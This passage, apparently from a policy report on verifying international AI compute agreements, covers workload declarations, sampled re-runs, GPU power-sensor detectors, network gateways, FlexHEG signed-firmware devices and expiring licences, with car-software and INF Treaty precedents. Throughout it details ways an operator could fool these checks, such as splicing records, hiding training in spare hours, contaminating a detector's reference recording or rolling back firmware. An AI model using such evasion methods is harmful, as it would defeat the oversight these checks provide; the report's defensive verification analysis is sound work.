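A verifier could respond by measuring AI hardware in normal use, as the researchers measured the cars, either continuously or without warning. An operator can slow a GPU for an hour's inspection and lose little work, but hiding the extra speed from a verifier who might be measuring at any time would mean never using it.

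But the comparison with cars is imperfect. The Volkswagens' software received no signal that there were instruments on board, whereas a puzzle reaches the GPU as a message, so the operator always knows that a test has begun. Sending the puzzle at a random moment only keeps the operator from preparing in advance. That is enough for the memory test, because the operator has to answer quickly and would need about a second to bring 60 gigabytes back from the host. It does not help to check a limit on speed, because an operator can slow a GPU almost at once.

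To detect hidden speed, the verifier needs measurements that do not depend on the GPU's software. Sensors could record the electric current the GPU draws, as Kimpson (2026) does in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, or all the data entering and leaving a data centre, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes.

Continuous measurement suits a cap on training operations, which limits what the machines do over months. It is less suited to a rule on what they are able to do, because operators can leave capacity unused until they need it. Suppose a verifier has watched 1,000 H200s run at half their usual speed for a year. The verifier would expect from that record that a forbidden run of 10^25 operations would take 584 days. If the operator expelled the inspectors and restored the normal power limit, the run would take 292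 days. A verifier planning for such a breakout should therefore assume the highest speed the hardware allows.

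## Checking the work a data centre declares

A functional test cannot prove that a GPU is slow, and signed reports on its firmware do not cover the programs it runs. Some proposals therefore let the operator change its software freely but require it to declare all the work its chips do. The verifier then checks that the declaration is accurate and complete.

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed version of this idea. Their working paper draws on 18 interviews with experts, though it had not gone through peer review when RAND released it. It covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They divide the verifier's task into four parts:

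- confirming that the declared work happened as described
- confirming that it followed the rules
- confirming that known data centres did no undeclared work
- confirming that there are no hidden data centres

A cheat will exploit whichever of the four parts is weakest, however strong the others are. The last part mostly involves tracking chips and finding buildings. The first three concern machines the verifier already knows about, where the main worry is a software change.

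### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it observes | Whom the verifier must trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code and data of each job, through signed logs | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Some versions exist, but experts doubt their security; insecure chips may need replacing |
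| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The makers of the taps and of the computer that analyses the data | Suitable taps and methods of analysis still need development |
| Analogue sensors, combined with re-running declared work | Power draw, temperature and similar signals; whether declared results can be reproduced | The makers of the sensors and of the computer that re-runs the work | Early experiments on single chips |
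| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Employees who know of a violation and will speak | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Interviewers' ability to notice lies | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and computer networks | The state that collects the intelligence | Already exists; outsiders cannot easily check its findings |

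Each of the six layers could in principle catch a cheat on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat them all, but some layers share weaknesses. The taps and the sensors both need a trusted computer to analyse their data, and a flaw in its design could defeat both. A small, loyal team could also keep a secret from both whistleblower programmes and interviewers. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, so an ordinary project has plenty of potential witnesses. A secret project might have far fewer, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues themselves expect that operators could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

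In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access. They argue that inspectors who can enter data centres, count chips and install cameras can often do without the ideal technology, most of which they expect will take years of research. They also favour limiting the data that can pass between groups of chips. In a 2025 overview, Harack and colleagues propose "digital perimeters" that record a cluster's traffic in a form the operator cannot later alter.

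### Re-running a sample of the work

Suppose an operator declares a training run on 10,000 H200s that lasts 292 days. One check would go as follows:

1. As the model trains, the operator saves a snapshot of its parameters every ten minutes. It also keeps the program, the training data and any random numbers used in each ten-minute segment.
2. The operator hashes each record and sends the hashes to the verifier. It can no longer alter a record without the hash giving it away.
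3. The verifier picks segments at random.
4. The operator loads the records for those segments into a computer that both sides trust, which compares them with the hashes.
5. The trusted computer starts from the snapshot at the beginning of a segment, runs the declared program on the declared data, and compares the result with the next snapshot.
6. Only a pass or a fail leaves the computer.

The second step must come before the third, because an operator that knew in advance which segments the verifier would choose could do the work in those segments honestly and invent the rest. For a chatbot, a segment would be a set of users' prompts and the model's answers.

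The trusted computer has to satisfy both the verifier and the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and run the chips, so that the operator cannot rig the results. The operator would guard the building, search people as they leave and perhaps surround the room with metal to block radio signals, so that nobody can steal the model. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". If the verifier has to buy the same model of GPU from a manufacturer in the operator's country, its machine and the operator's could contain the same backdoor. In that case, the verifier could repeat some of the work on another company's chips, which should give approximately the same results.

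Storage is a smaller obstacle. The run has about 42,000 segments. If each snapshot took up 671 gigabytes, the size of DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits per parameter, they would fit on about 14,000 two-terabyte drives, which would cost $1.3 million at the $90 a drive that Baker and colleagues quote. Full snapshots also contain the training program's working values and would be several times larger, but storing them would still cost little compared with 10,000 GPUs.

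Users' prompts raise a privacy problem because they may include medical or government secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts for only a few days, but the verifier would then have to choose its samples within those days.

### How many segments to check

If a share p of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − p)^k. When 1 per cent are false, 300 checks give the verifier about a 95 per cent chance of finding one (1 − 0.99^300). The total number of segments hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million segments as for 42,000.

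The table applies this to the 10,000 H200s, which perform about 10^26 operations in 292 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Share of segments that are false | Operations this could hide | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10^25 | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 10^24 | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 10^23 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 per cent | 10^22 | 29,956 |

A secret run of 10^25 operations would take a tenth of the cluster's work, and 29 checks would probably expose it. Smaller violations take many more checks to find, so if algorithmic progress makes a run of 10^23 operations dangerous, the verifier needs a hundred times as many as for 10^25.

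Re-running 300 segments would repeat about 0.7 per cent of the cluster's work, which would occupy roughly 71 H200s for all 292 days. Five-minute segments would halve the repeated work but require twice as many snapshots. The calculation assumes all segments contain the same amount of work. If they don't, the verifier should pick large ones more often, because otherwise the operator could put its false records in a few very large segments.

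### Why honest results differ

Running the same program twice on the same data can give slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

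A GPU divides a long sum among many threads and may combine their results in whatever order they finish, because waiting for a fixed order takes time. A different model of GPU may also divide the sum differently. Either can change the result slightly, and in a chatbot that can change which token comes next when two are almost equally likely. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

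Baker and colleagues think operators can remove these random differences when a model answers queries. The operator would record the seeds of its random-number generators and use whole numbers, which computers add exactly. It would also re-run each batch of queries together, because some mixture-of-experts models process a query differently depending on the others in its batch. Training is harder to repeat exactly, although in some experiments they cite, the random differences were small compared with the effects of cheating.

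When exact repetition is impractical, the verifier must tolerate some differences between the results. *DiFR* (2025) presents two ways of comparing a model's answers with a trusted re-run. The first, Token-DiFR, uses only the text to check whether the operator honestly sampled each token from the claimed model. The trusted computer must use the same random seed as the operator.

The second, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token. These carry more information than the token, but there are too many to store. Both sides therefore multiply their list of activations, a, by the same random matrix, P, to get a short fingerprint, f = Pa. If the list has 4,096 numbers and the fingerprint has 32, the operator stores 128 times less data. Lists that differ only by rounding have nearly identical fingerprints, while a different model will usually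 produce a clearly different fingerprint.

A verifier can choose the tolerance by repeating honest work many times and setting a limit that nearly all the differences between runs stay under. If one honest segment in 1,000 still exceeds the limit, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A looser limit causes fewer false alarms but lets a dishonest operator change more without being detected, for example by choosing between almost equally likely tokens to spell out a hidden message.

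*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fingerprints and re-running snapshots as methods that need little computation but give statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, would give a cryptographic guarantee, but such proofs still require a lot of computation for AI.

### Records that reproduce but are false

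A perfect match shows that the declared program gives the declared result, but not that the operator's machines ever ran it. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to exploit this.

An operator could join the records of two separate training runs and present them as one. Only the segment containing the join would be false, and checking 300 of the 42,000 segments at random would have a 0.7 per cent chance of including it. Running a test that takes little compute on every segment works better, because the parameters would change abruptly at the join.

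A program could also fake training by decoding finished parameters hidden in the training data and copying them into the model. Re-running the program wouldn't reveal this, because it would reproduce the result exactly. As a defence, the verifier could require the operator to divide the program into standard parts. The verifier could then substitute its own version of the part that calculates how to adjust the parameters.

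An operator could overstate how much work it did. It could run a job once and declare it twice, or declare a program that includes pointless calculations and skip them when running it. Either trick would free chips for something else. The verifier can search for duplicates and examine the code for unnecessary steps, though Baker and colleagues consider the second task difficult. They also acknowledge that these defences are rules of thumb, that researchers have done little to test them, and that a new attack might defeat them.

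### Accounting for undeclared work

The verifier takes all its samples from the operator's list of declared work. If an operator trains a secret model and leaves it off the list, every check will pass. The verifier therefore has to estimate how much work the machines did in total and subtract what the operator declared.

One method is to count the hours that the chips were running and compare them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

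hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed efficiency)

It is hard for the verifier to choose what efficiency to assume, because real programs use anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of a chip's peak speed. If the assumed efficiency is too low, a skilled operator can finish the declared work early and do secret work in the time left over. If it is too high, an honest operator with mediocre software cannot account for all its hours.

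A verifier can also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. But the energy per operation depends on clock speed, temperature and the type of calculation, so power alone gives only a rough estimate. Kimpson mentions related work from 2026 that found much tighter limits on hidden computing when the verifier could re-run the declared work.

### Network taps and bandwidth limits

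A network tap records the data passing through a cable. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but these connections carry terabytes per second, and their designs are often proprietary. A tap between servers that recorded 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it could store only a random sample. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program. This layer therefore has no accuracy figures.

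*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and colleagues, proposes tapping only the cables between a data centre and the outside world, with a device in which no processor has to be trusted by both sides. A gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves. The verifier can later ask for the data behind any hash and have a trusted facility re-run the work that produced it. The gateway also rewrites parts of each message's header and evens out the timing of messages, because an operator could hide information in either. An optical splitter lets the operator read every hash on its way to the verifier and confirm that nothing else leaks out.

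This design is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of secret training out of the data centre, but it does not prevent the training itself. If the operator managed to hide one kilobyte per second in the traffic, sending out a model of 671 gigabytes would take about 21 years. Inspectors would still have to watch the building, since someone could carry the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far the device exists only as a design.

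A bandwidth limit makes some kinds of undeclared work impractical instead of detecting them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. Answering queries requires little outside traffic because only text goes in and out. Training, however, normally requires groups of chips to exchange their adjustments to the whole model after every step.

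Suppose the 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens per second, at 200 bytes each including the packaging that chatbot services add. A limit of 20 megabytes per second would allow this output. Training a model with 70 billion parameters would require sending 140 gigabytes of adjustments at each step, at 16 bits per parameter, which would take almost two hours under the same limit. Over 10,000 steps, communication alone would take more than two years.

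Better training methods could undermine this limit. If the groups needed to exchange adjustments only once every 500 steps, the same run would spend about 39 hours on communication. Scher and Thiergart list such advances among the main difficulties for verification. The limit must also be in a cable or in a device that the verifier controls, not in a switch that the operator's administrators can reconfigure.

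### What power readings can detect

Workload classification means inferring from outside measurements what kind of program a machine is running. Ansari cites 95 per cent accuracy in using measurements such as power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training across ten kinds of model. That result comes from a cooperative setting, and nobody had systematically tested the method on users trying to disguise their work.

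Later studies ran such tests on a small scale. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), by Gargiulo and Kulp, measures the current a GPU draws. According to Kimpson, the paper's classifier was 97 per cent accurate at separating training from other work, even on model families it had not seen. Its detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent against a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, a light kind of training that adjusts only a small addition to a model. A second test, which looked for the moment when the program updates the model, raised the rate to at least 98 per cent.

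Kimpson takes the opposite approach and trains the detector only on permitted work. He clamped a current sensor around a power cable of one H200 and recorded the chip while it was idle, while it processed prompts and while it generated answers. The detector compares later readings with this reference and flags anything unfamiliar. On the test day, it caught all 188 complete episodes of training he had hidden between periods of answering queries, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

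The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 29 minutes of that time. Kimpson's statistical upper limit for false alarms while the chip writes answers is 6.3 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce 63,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate may be far lower, but half an hour of data is too little to show that.

The experiment also used a small model of 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. Kimpson did not test diluted low-rank adaptation, which had caused the most trouble in earlier studies. A detector that works in one laboratory may also fail in another. When Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own recordings, one missed a training program that ran alongside the chatbot, and the other caught it but also classified all prompt processing as training.

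### Three software changes under this scheme

Suppose the operator of the 10,000 H200s installs a more efficient program, which raises their speed from 40 to 50 per cent of peak. If the operator declares the update, it has broken no rule, but a power monitor like Kimpson's may still raise an alarm within seconds because its reference doesn't include the new program. Inspectors would then have to record the new program, preferably over several days, because Kimpson's monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days when its reference came from a single session. An operator that updates its software every week would need almost constant recording, so this layer restricts software changes more than the scheme intends.

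An operator could also keep the update secret and declare the old program. It would finish the declared work 58 days early, leaving enough time for a hidden run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Re-running the declared work would reveal nothing if both programs give the same results within the tolerance. Accounting would also reveal nothing if the verifier assumed an efficiency of 40 per cent. If the verifier assumed 50 per cent, it would find a fifth of the hours unexplained at the next audit, but it would find the same gap for an honest operator that had never improved its program. The power monitor has the best chance of detecting the hidden training, which may look different from the declared work.

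Suppose the operator switches the cluster from answering queries to training. If it declares the switch, the verifier can re-run samples and count the operations towards any cap. If it doesn't, the power monitor might detect the switch within seconds, if Kimpson's result holds for large clusters and real attempts to disguise training. The gateway would also record fewer answers leaving the building. At the next audit, the operator would have to account for the missing hours, and inventing answers would not help much because the trusted computer would re-run some of them. A bandwidth limit would make it hard to train across several groups of 128 chips, though it would not reveal the switch. At the speed assumed earlier, one group would need more than two years to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

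The third change is to the software that keeps the records, and the outcome depends on what the operator alters. If the altered software rewrites an old record, the hash will not match when the verifier asks for that record. If it writes false records from the start, random checks will probably find one at the next audit, as long as at least 1 per cent of the records are false. If it leaves out some jobs, random checks cannot find them, and only the accounting, the sensors or an employee can reveal that they are missing. The verifier does not have to inspect the record-keeping software in any of these cases.

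The verifier's own records are more sensitive to contamination. Kimpson's detector uses a recording of about 28 minutes of permitted work to decide how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. When he added 90 seconds of training to that recording, the detector missed a training program running beside a chatbot, and it raised no more alarms on permitted work than before. An operator that slipped some training into the recording session could therefore disable the detector without anyone noticing.

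Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and later run some known training to check whether the detector flags it. Ordinary training would be a poor test, because the sabotaged detector still flagged more than 99 per cent of it. The inspectors would have to disguise their training as skilfully as a cheating operator would.

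## Hardware built to accept jointly approved updates

Under the schemes described so far, an operator can install any software and the verifier tries to detect the consequences. Another approach is to build hardware that works only with firmware all the parties have approved. The most detailed proposal of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), the subject of three reports that the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned.

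### A second processor next to the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) outlines a design in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a small computer called the guarantee processor. Instructions and data travelling to and from the chip pass through this processor. It can sign statements about what the chip has done and enforce rules by blocking the chip from operating.

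The enclosure stops the operator from simply removing the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one detects the attempt and wipes the secret keys or destroys the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use. A promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an operator that no longer minded being caught could open a tamper-evident one and keep using the hardware without supervision.

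The devices would work together to enforce, for example, a cap on training operations. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each device added every incoming total to its own, the first would record 5,000 operations when there were only 3,000. Each device therefore keeps a separate figure for every chip that contributed, sends this list with its data, and replaces a figure only when it receives a higher one for the same chip. The list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

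An operator might try to restart the count by taking a partly trained model out of the cluster and bringing it back as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors vouch for incoming data, or that the devices accept it only after a delay. With a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, training a model with 10^27 operations would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

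All of this assumes that each device knows how much work its own chip has done. If the device relies on the chip's counters, altered firmware on the chip could falsify them. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations. They suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU for this task.

| Part | What exists | What is still a proposal |
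|---|---|---|
| Control of updates | Devices that accept only signed firmware and refuse older versions | Devices that require signatures from several states |
| Guarantee processor | Programmable processors in GPUs and network cards; open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra | A processor that rival states have reviewed and accepted |
| Enclosure | Four small security devices with the top rating under an American standard, as of April 2025 | An enclosure for AI chips that give off up to 1,200 watts of heat |
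| Access to the chip's data | Network cards that see traffic between servers and can read GPU memory | Reliable checks that the chip performed the operations it declared |
| Enforcement of rules | A prototype that measures power draw | Automatic checks across a large cluster |

Nobody has yet combined these parts into a working system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes FlexHEG devices as "conceptual", and in April 2026 Ansari still classed such designs as needing research and lacking working prototypes.

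### One update from proposal to installation

Suppose that states A and B have a treaty under which both must sign every update. Their devices run version 7 of the firmware, which caps training runs at 10^25 operations, and they have agreed that version 8 will lower the cap to 3 × 10^24. The update could go as follows:

1. Engineers publish the source code of version 8 and a description of every change.
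2. Reviewers in each state read the code, looking for mistakes and hidden functions.
3. Each state compiles the code on its own computers. Because the build is reproducible, both should get a file with the same hash.
4. Each state signs that hash with its private key.
5. The operator downloads the file and both signatures, and passes them to the device.
6. The device computes the file's hash and checks each signature against its list of authorised signers. A second signature from the same state doesn't count.
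7. The device checks that the file's version number is higher than that of the installed firmware.
8. The device installs version 8 and restarts.
9. The device sends each state a signed report with the new version number and hash.

Petrie and Aarne give program code for the sixth step that works for any "k of n" rule, which requires at least k of n authorised parties to sign. Here k and n are both two. A treaty could also set different requirements for different updates, such as a smaller majority for changing one setting within an agreed range.

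An update can also change the list of signers, so reviewers should check that part of the code first. A hidden change there could let one state approve every later version alone.

### Why a device must refuse older versions

Version 7 still has two valid signatures after version 8 comes out. If the device checked only signatures, an operator could reinstall version 7 and train up to the old cap. An older version may also contain a known security flaw that lets the operator switch off the rules entirely.

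Rollback protection, the usual way to stop an operator from reinstalling older firmware, stores a minimum version number in protected memory. The device refuses any firmware with a lower number, whoever signed it. The signatures must also cover the version number, or the operator could relabel version 7 as version 9.

The device should raise its minimum allowed version only once the new version has started properly. Otherwise, a failed installation could leave it with no firmware it is allowed to run. If version 8 turns out to be faulty after the minimum has been raised, operators cannot go back to version 7. The states have to sign a version 9, even if it contains the same code as version 7.

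Rollback protection does nothing on a device that never installs the update. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could delay its own update until the other state had finished updating. The delaying state would then be the only one able to break the new rule.

A physical attack might also get around the check. Disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks a signature can make a false signature pass. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check.

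### Licences that expire

An expiring usage licence limits such delays. The licence is a short signed file that lets a device run until a certain date and specifies the oldest firmware version it may use. Once the states start issuing licences that require version 8, a device with version 7 can run only until its current licence expires. If licences last three months, an operator can put off an update for at most three months before losing the use of the chip.

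The device doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can bring the licence on a disk. A secure site could also receive it through a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The device does need either a clock that the operator cannot set back or a way to count the chip's working cycles. If it counts cycles, an operator might save up permitted use by leaving chips idle.

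Ansari describes a variant that puts the licence check inside the AI chip. About 10,000 small blocks of circuitry would each hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 0.5 per cent to the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one guarantee processor, but no single enclosure would protect them.

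Petrie and Aarne think a manufacturer might be able to add a simple licence check to existing chips through a firmware update before the rest of FlexHEG is ready, although this would be less secure than using a separate processor.

### When one state refuses to sign

Suppose researchers find a flaw in version 8 that lets an attacker take control of the guarantee processor over the network. State A's engineers write a fix, version 9, and A signs it within two days. State B refuses to sign. It may want a concession on the training cap, or it may need more time to check for a backdoor, since A could use an urgent fix to slip one in. The result depends on what the devices do when their licences for version 8 run out.

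| When the licence expires | The security flaw | The operators | State B's bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device keeps running | Remains on every device | Lose no computing power | B can block the fix but cannot interrupt anyone's work |
| The device slows down | Remains, unless the slow mode avoids the faulty code | Can run small jobs, but large training runs take much longer | Moderate, and it grows with time |
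| The device stops | Attackers can no longer misuse the AI chip | Lose everything, including services for the public | Very high |

If a cluster of 10,000 H200s running at 40 per cent of peak speed stopped for a month, it would lose about 10^25 operations, as many as the old cap allowed for an entire training run. If the devices slowed to a tenth of their normal speed instead, a training run of that size would take 292 days rather than 29, but a chatbot could still serve some of its users.

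B's own chips would slow down or stop too, which discourages B from refusing without good reason. But if A has ten times as many chips, A loses ten times as much computing power. The most dangerous case in Aarne and Petrie's analysis is a state that has secretly disabled the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign anything, which would shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

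Aarne and Petrie propose letting some of the parties extend the life of the current version when they cannot all agree on a new one. This would keep the chips running with the flaw unfixed. It is also awkward for two states, because a majority would require both of them. If one signature were enough, B could publicly agree to a stricter version and secretly extend the old one for its own data centre.

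Attestation would expose the old version on any chip that reports, but B could claim that the chips that don't report were lost in transit. Each state could also keep its signing key in a tamper-proof device that numbers every signature, so that the state cannot secretly sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

For two states, slowing down seems the best of the three, since it pressures both to agree without cutting off every service at once. The treaty would have to define the slow mode in advance and prevent either state from withdrawing it. But a mode that nobody can withdraw may also be impossible to repair if researchers later find a flaw in it.

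A device cannot tell whether a complete new firmware file only repairs a flaw or also changes a rule, so a fast route for security fixes that accepted such files could also let rule changes through. But a device can check that a new setting lies within an agreed range. The states could therefore require only one signature to switch off a faulty feature on a fixed list, provided that the chip can still do ordinary work without that feature.

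### How carmakers get approval for software updates

Governments already control software updates to cars. Before a carmaker can sell a new model in many countries, an authority tests examples and approves the type. A later software update can make the cars differ from those the authority tested. UN Regulation No. 156 addresses this problem. According to Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, the regulation is meant to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its approval.

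*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in the Official Journal of the European Union, entered into force in January 2021. It requires the manufacturer to consider three questions about an update:

- whether entries in the vehicle's approval documents will need to change
- whether the earlier test results no longer cover the modified vehicle
- whether a change to the vehicle's functions will affect its approval

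If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer must obtain an extension or a new approval from the authority. The manufacturer must also record each update's purpose, the systems the update may affect, whether approval was sought, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. A change of settings also counts as an update, which matters for AI hardware because an administrator can join two clusters by changing only the network settings.

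To check a car, an inspector plugs a reader into its diagnostic port, the socket garages use to look up faults. The software may have an identification number, called an RXSWIN, for each regulation that applies to it. Law Insider's *Rx Software Identification Number (RXSWIN) definition* gives the example of a brake update that leads to an extended approval, after which the braking system's number must change. If the car does not store these numbers, the regulation requires the manufacturer to declare the software versions to the authority and keep the declaration up to date. The inspector must be able to read those versions through the port.

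The three questions would transfer quite well to AI chips. If an update switched on the H100's 12 disabled processing units, the performance figure in the approval documents would be wrong and the old speed tests would no longer apply. A routine repair that affected neither the figure nor the tests could go ahead without new approval. NVIDIA's driver 470.05 would have been a harder case, because the company apparently did not know that the driver removed the mining limit and might have answered no to all three questions.

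The regulation also relies on the manufacturer more than an arms-control treaty could. The manufacturer assesses its own updates, while the authority certifies that it has a proper process for doing so. The version number comes from the car's own software, so it has the same weakness as the one on an AI server's screen. The regulation does, however, require the manufacturer to describe how it protects the RXSWIN from manipulation. Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering company, also lists a requirement to restore a car's function if an update fails. That is sensible for road safety, but a device that enforces a treaty must not let an operator return to old rules by deliberately making an update fail.

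Even friendly governments have had trouble sharing responsibility for the system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Germany reported a case in which assessment and enforcement were difficult because one authority had certified the manufacturer's update process and another had approved the vehicle. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan asks whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can see the manufacturer's software register. Before the first update, two rival states would need to agree on how to divide responsibility and who can see the register, and each would probably insist on its own copy.

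### Cost and delay

FlexHEG would add hardware to every AI chip and might slow it down. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if a regulation required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. These figures are not estimates of the actual cost. They calculate that encrypting all the data an H100 exchanges with other GPUs in its server would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, although dedicated circuits could do the work instead. Ansari considers it an open question how much passing everything through a guarantee processor would slow the chip.

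The delay is a more serious problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the device to all leading designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance in the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

They suggest starting with add-on parts for existing servers, such as a modified network card and an enclosure around a tray or rack. A project costing between $10 million and $100 million could develop these parts, and deployment might take two to four years if the parts fit easily. But a network card can monitor only the data passing between servers. To check work within one server, it would have to read the GPUs' memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker may be able to falsify those readings.

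### Existing chips without the device

Aarne and Petrie propose registering existing AI chips and inspecting them in other ways until they become obsolete. This helps only with chips that inspectors can find, and millions have no known owner.

Old chips also stay dangerous for longer than the estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years suggests, because that estimate concerns the most advanced models, which need more computing power every year. If algorithms improve by a factor of three a year, a task that takes 1,000 H200s today would take about 17 after 3.7 years. A hidden stock of old chips would therefore become more useful for reaching a particular forbidden ability, even if its owner could no longer use it to compete with the leading companies.

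### Who controls everyone's hardware

Whoever can sign updates and licences has power over every device that requires them. A government could use that power to censor AI models or to slow the chips of a political opponent. A thief who stole enough keys could do the same, and a mistake in a jointly approved update could disable chips around the world.

In Aarne and Petrie's design, the main protection against deliberate abuse is that every major state must sign each update. This requirement also makes rules hard to tighten, because the state most willing to take risks can block any change. Requiring only a large majority would be faster, but the majority could then write a rule that slowed mainly one rival's chips. Smaller states might share a single signature as a bloc, which would give each of them little influence.

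Aarne and Petrie also propose a basic set of permitted uses that no update could remove, which they compare to a bill of rights. It would protect people who run small programs, but it has the same drawback as the permanent slow mode. A generous set could allow dangerous work as algorithms improve, and the states could not narrow it.

### Distrust of foreign chips

A state may also suspect that a rival has hidden a backdoor in the device itself. As a precedent, Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie would prefer an open design that engineers from all sides develop together, justifying every choice. Inspectors would also have to watch production and compare randomly chosen chips with the design.

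If the two sides cannot work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every chip would contain both processors and run only while their outputs matched. A backdoor in one processor could not approve a forbidden job, because the other's output would differ. Using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of a chip's price. It would also make sabotage easier, since either side could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A third processor would allow a majority vote, but both sides would have to trust whoever made it.

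Enclosures are harder to check than processors, because physical security is a less developed science than cryptography and makers tend to keep their methods secret. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make the enclosures for the other side's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them secure. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break into the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device. A treaty that relied on FlexHEG would therefore still need inspectors to check for damaged seals on site. Ansari argues that this kind of tamper evidence is a more suitable standard than making devices impossible to open.

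## Missile launchers whose permitted role depended on software or reversible changes

Missile treaties have faced a similar problem, because a launcher that is allowed to fire one missile can sometimes fire a forbidden one after a modest change. The United States and Russia argued for years about a land-based launcher that the Americans said could not fire cruise missiles, partly because it lacked the software.

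### What the INF Treaty counted as a launcher

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers. The ban covered both ballistic missiles, which follow an arc, and cruise missiles, which fly on wings. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The US Navy could therefore keep its Tomahawk cruise missiles at sea, but the United States had to destroy a land-based version, the BGM-109G.

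Looking at a launcher may not reveal which missiles it can fire. The treaty, whose text the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, therefore relied largely on what launchers had already done:

- If a launcher had contained or launched a particular type of ground-launched missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of that missile.
- If a party had tested a launcher with a ground-launched missile, all launchers of that type counted as tested in the same way.
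- A ballistic missile developed and tested only to intercept objects above the earth's surface was exempt.
- A party could test a sea-based cruise missile from land if the launcher was fixed, served only for tests and looked different from a launcher for ground-launched cruise missiles.

Under the first two rules, inspectors did not have to work out what each launcher could do. A single launch of a banned missile would have determined the status of every launcher of that type, including those that had only held something else. But the treaty's definitions do not specify how different two launchers must be to count as separate types, and none of its launcher rules mentions software.

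### The dispute over Aegis Ashore

Aegis Ashore is a land-based version of the missile defence system on American warships. According to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*, the United States built sites at Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland, each with room for 24 SM-3 interceptors. The interceptors sit in a Mk-41, a block of vertical launch tubes that warships also use to fire Tomahawks.

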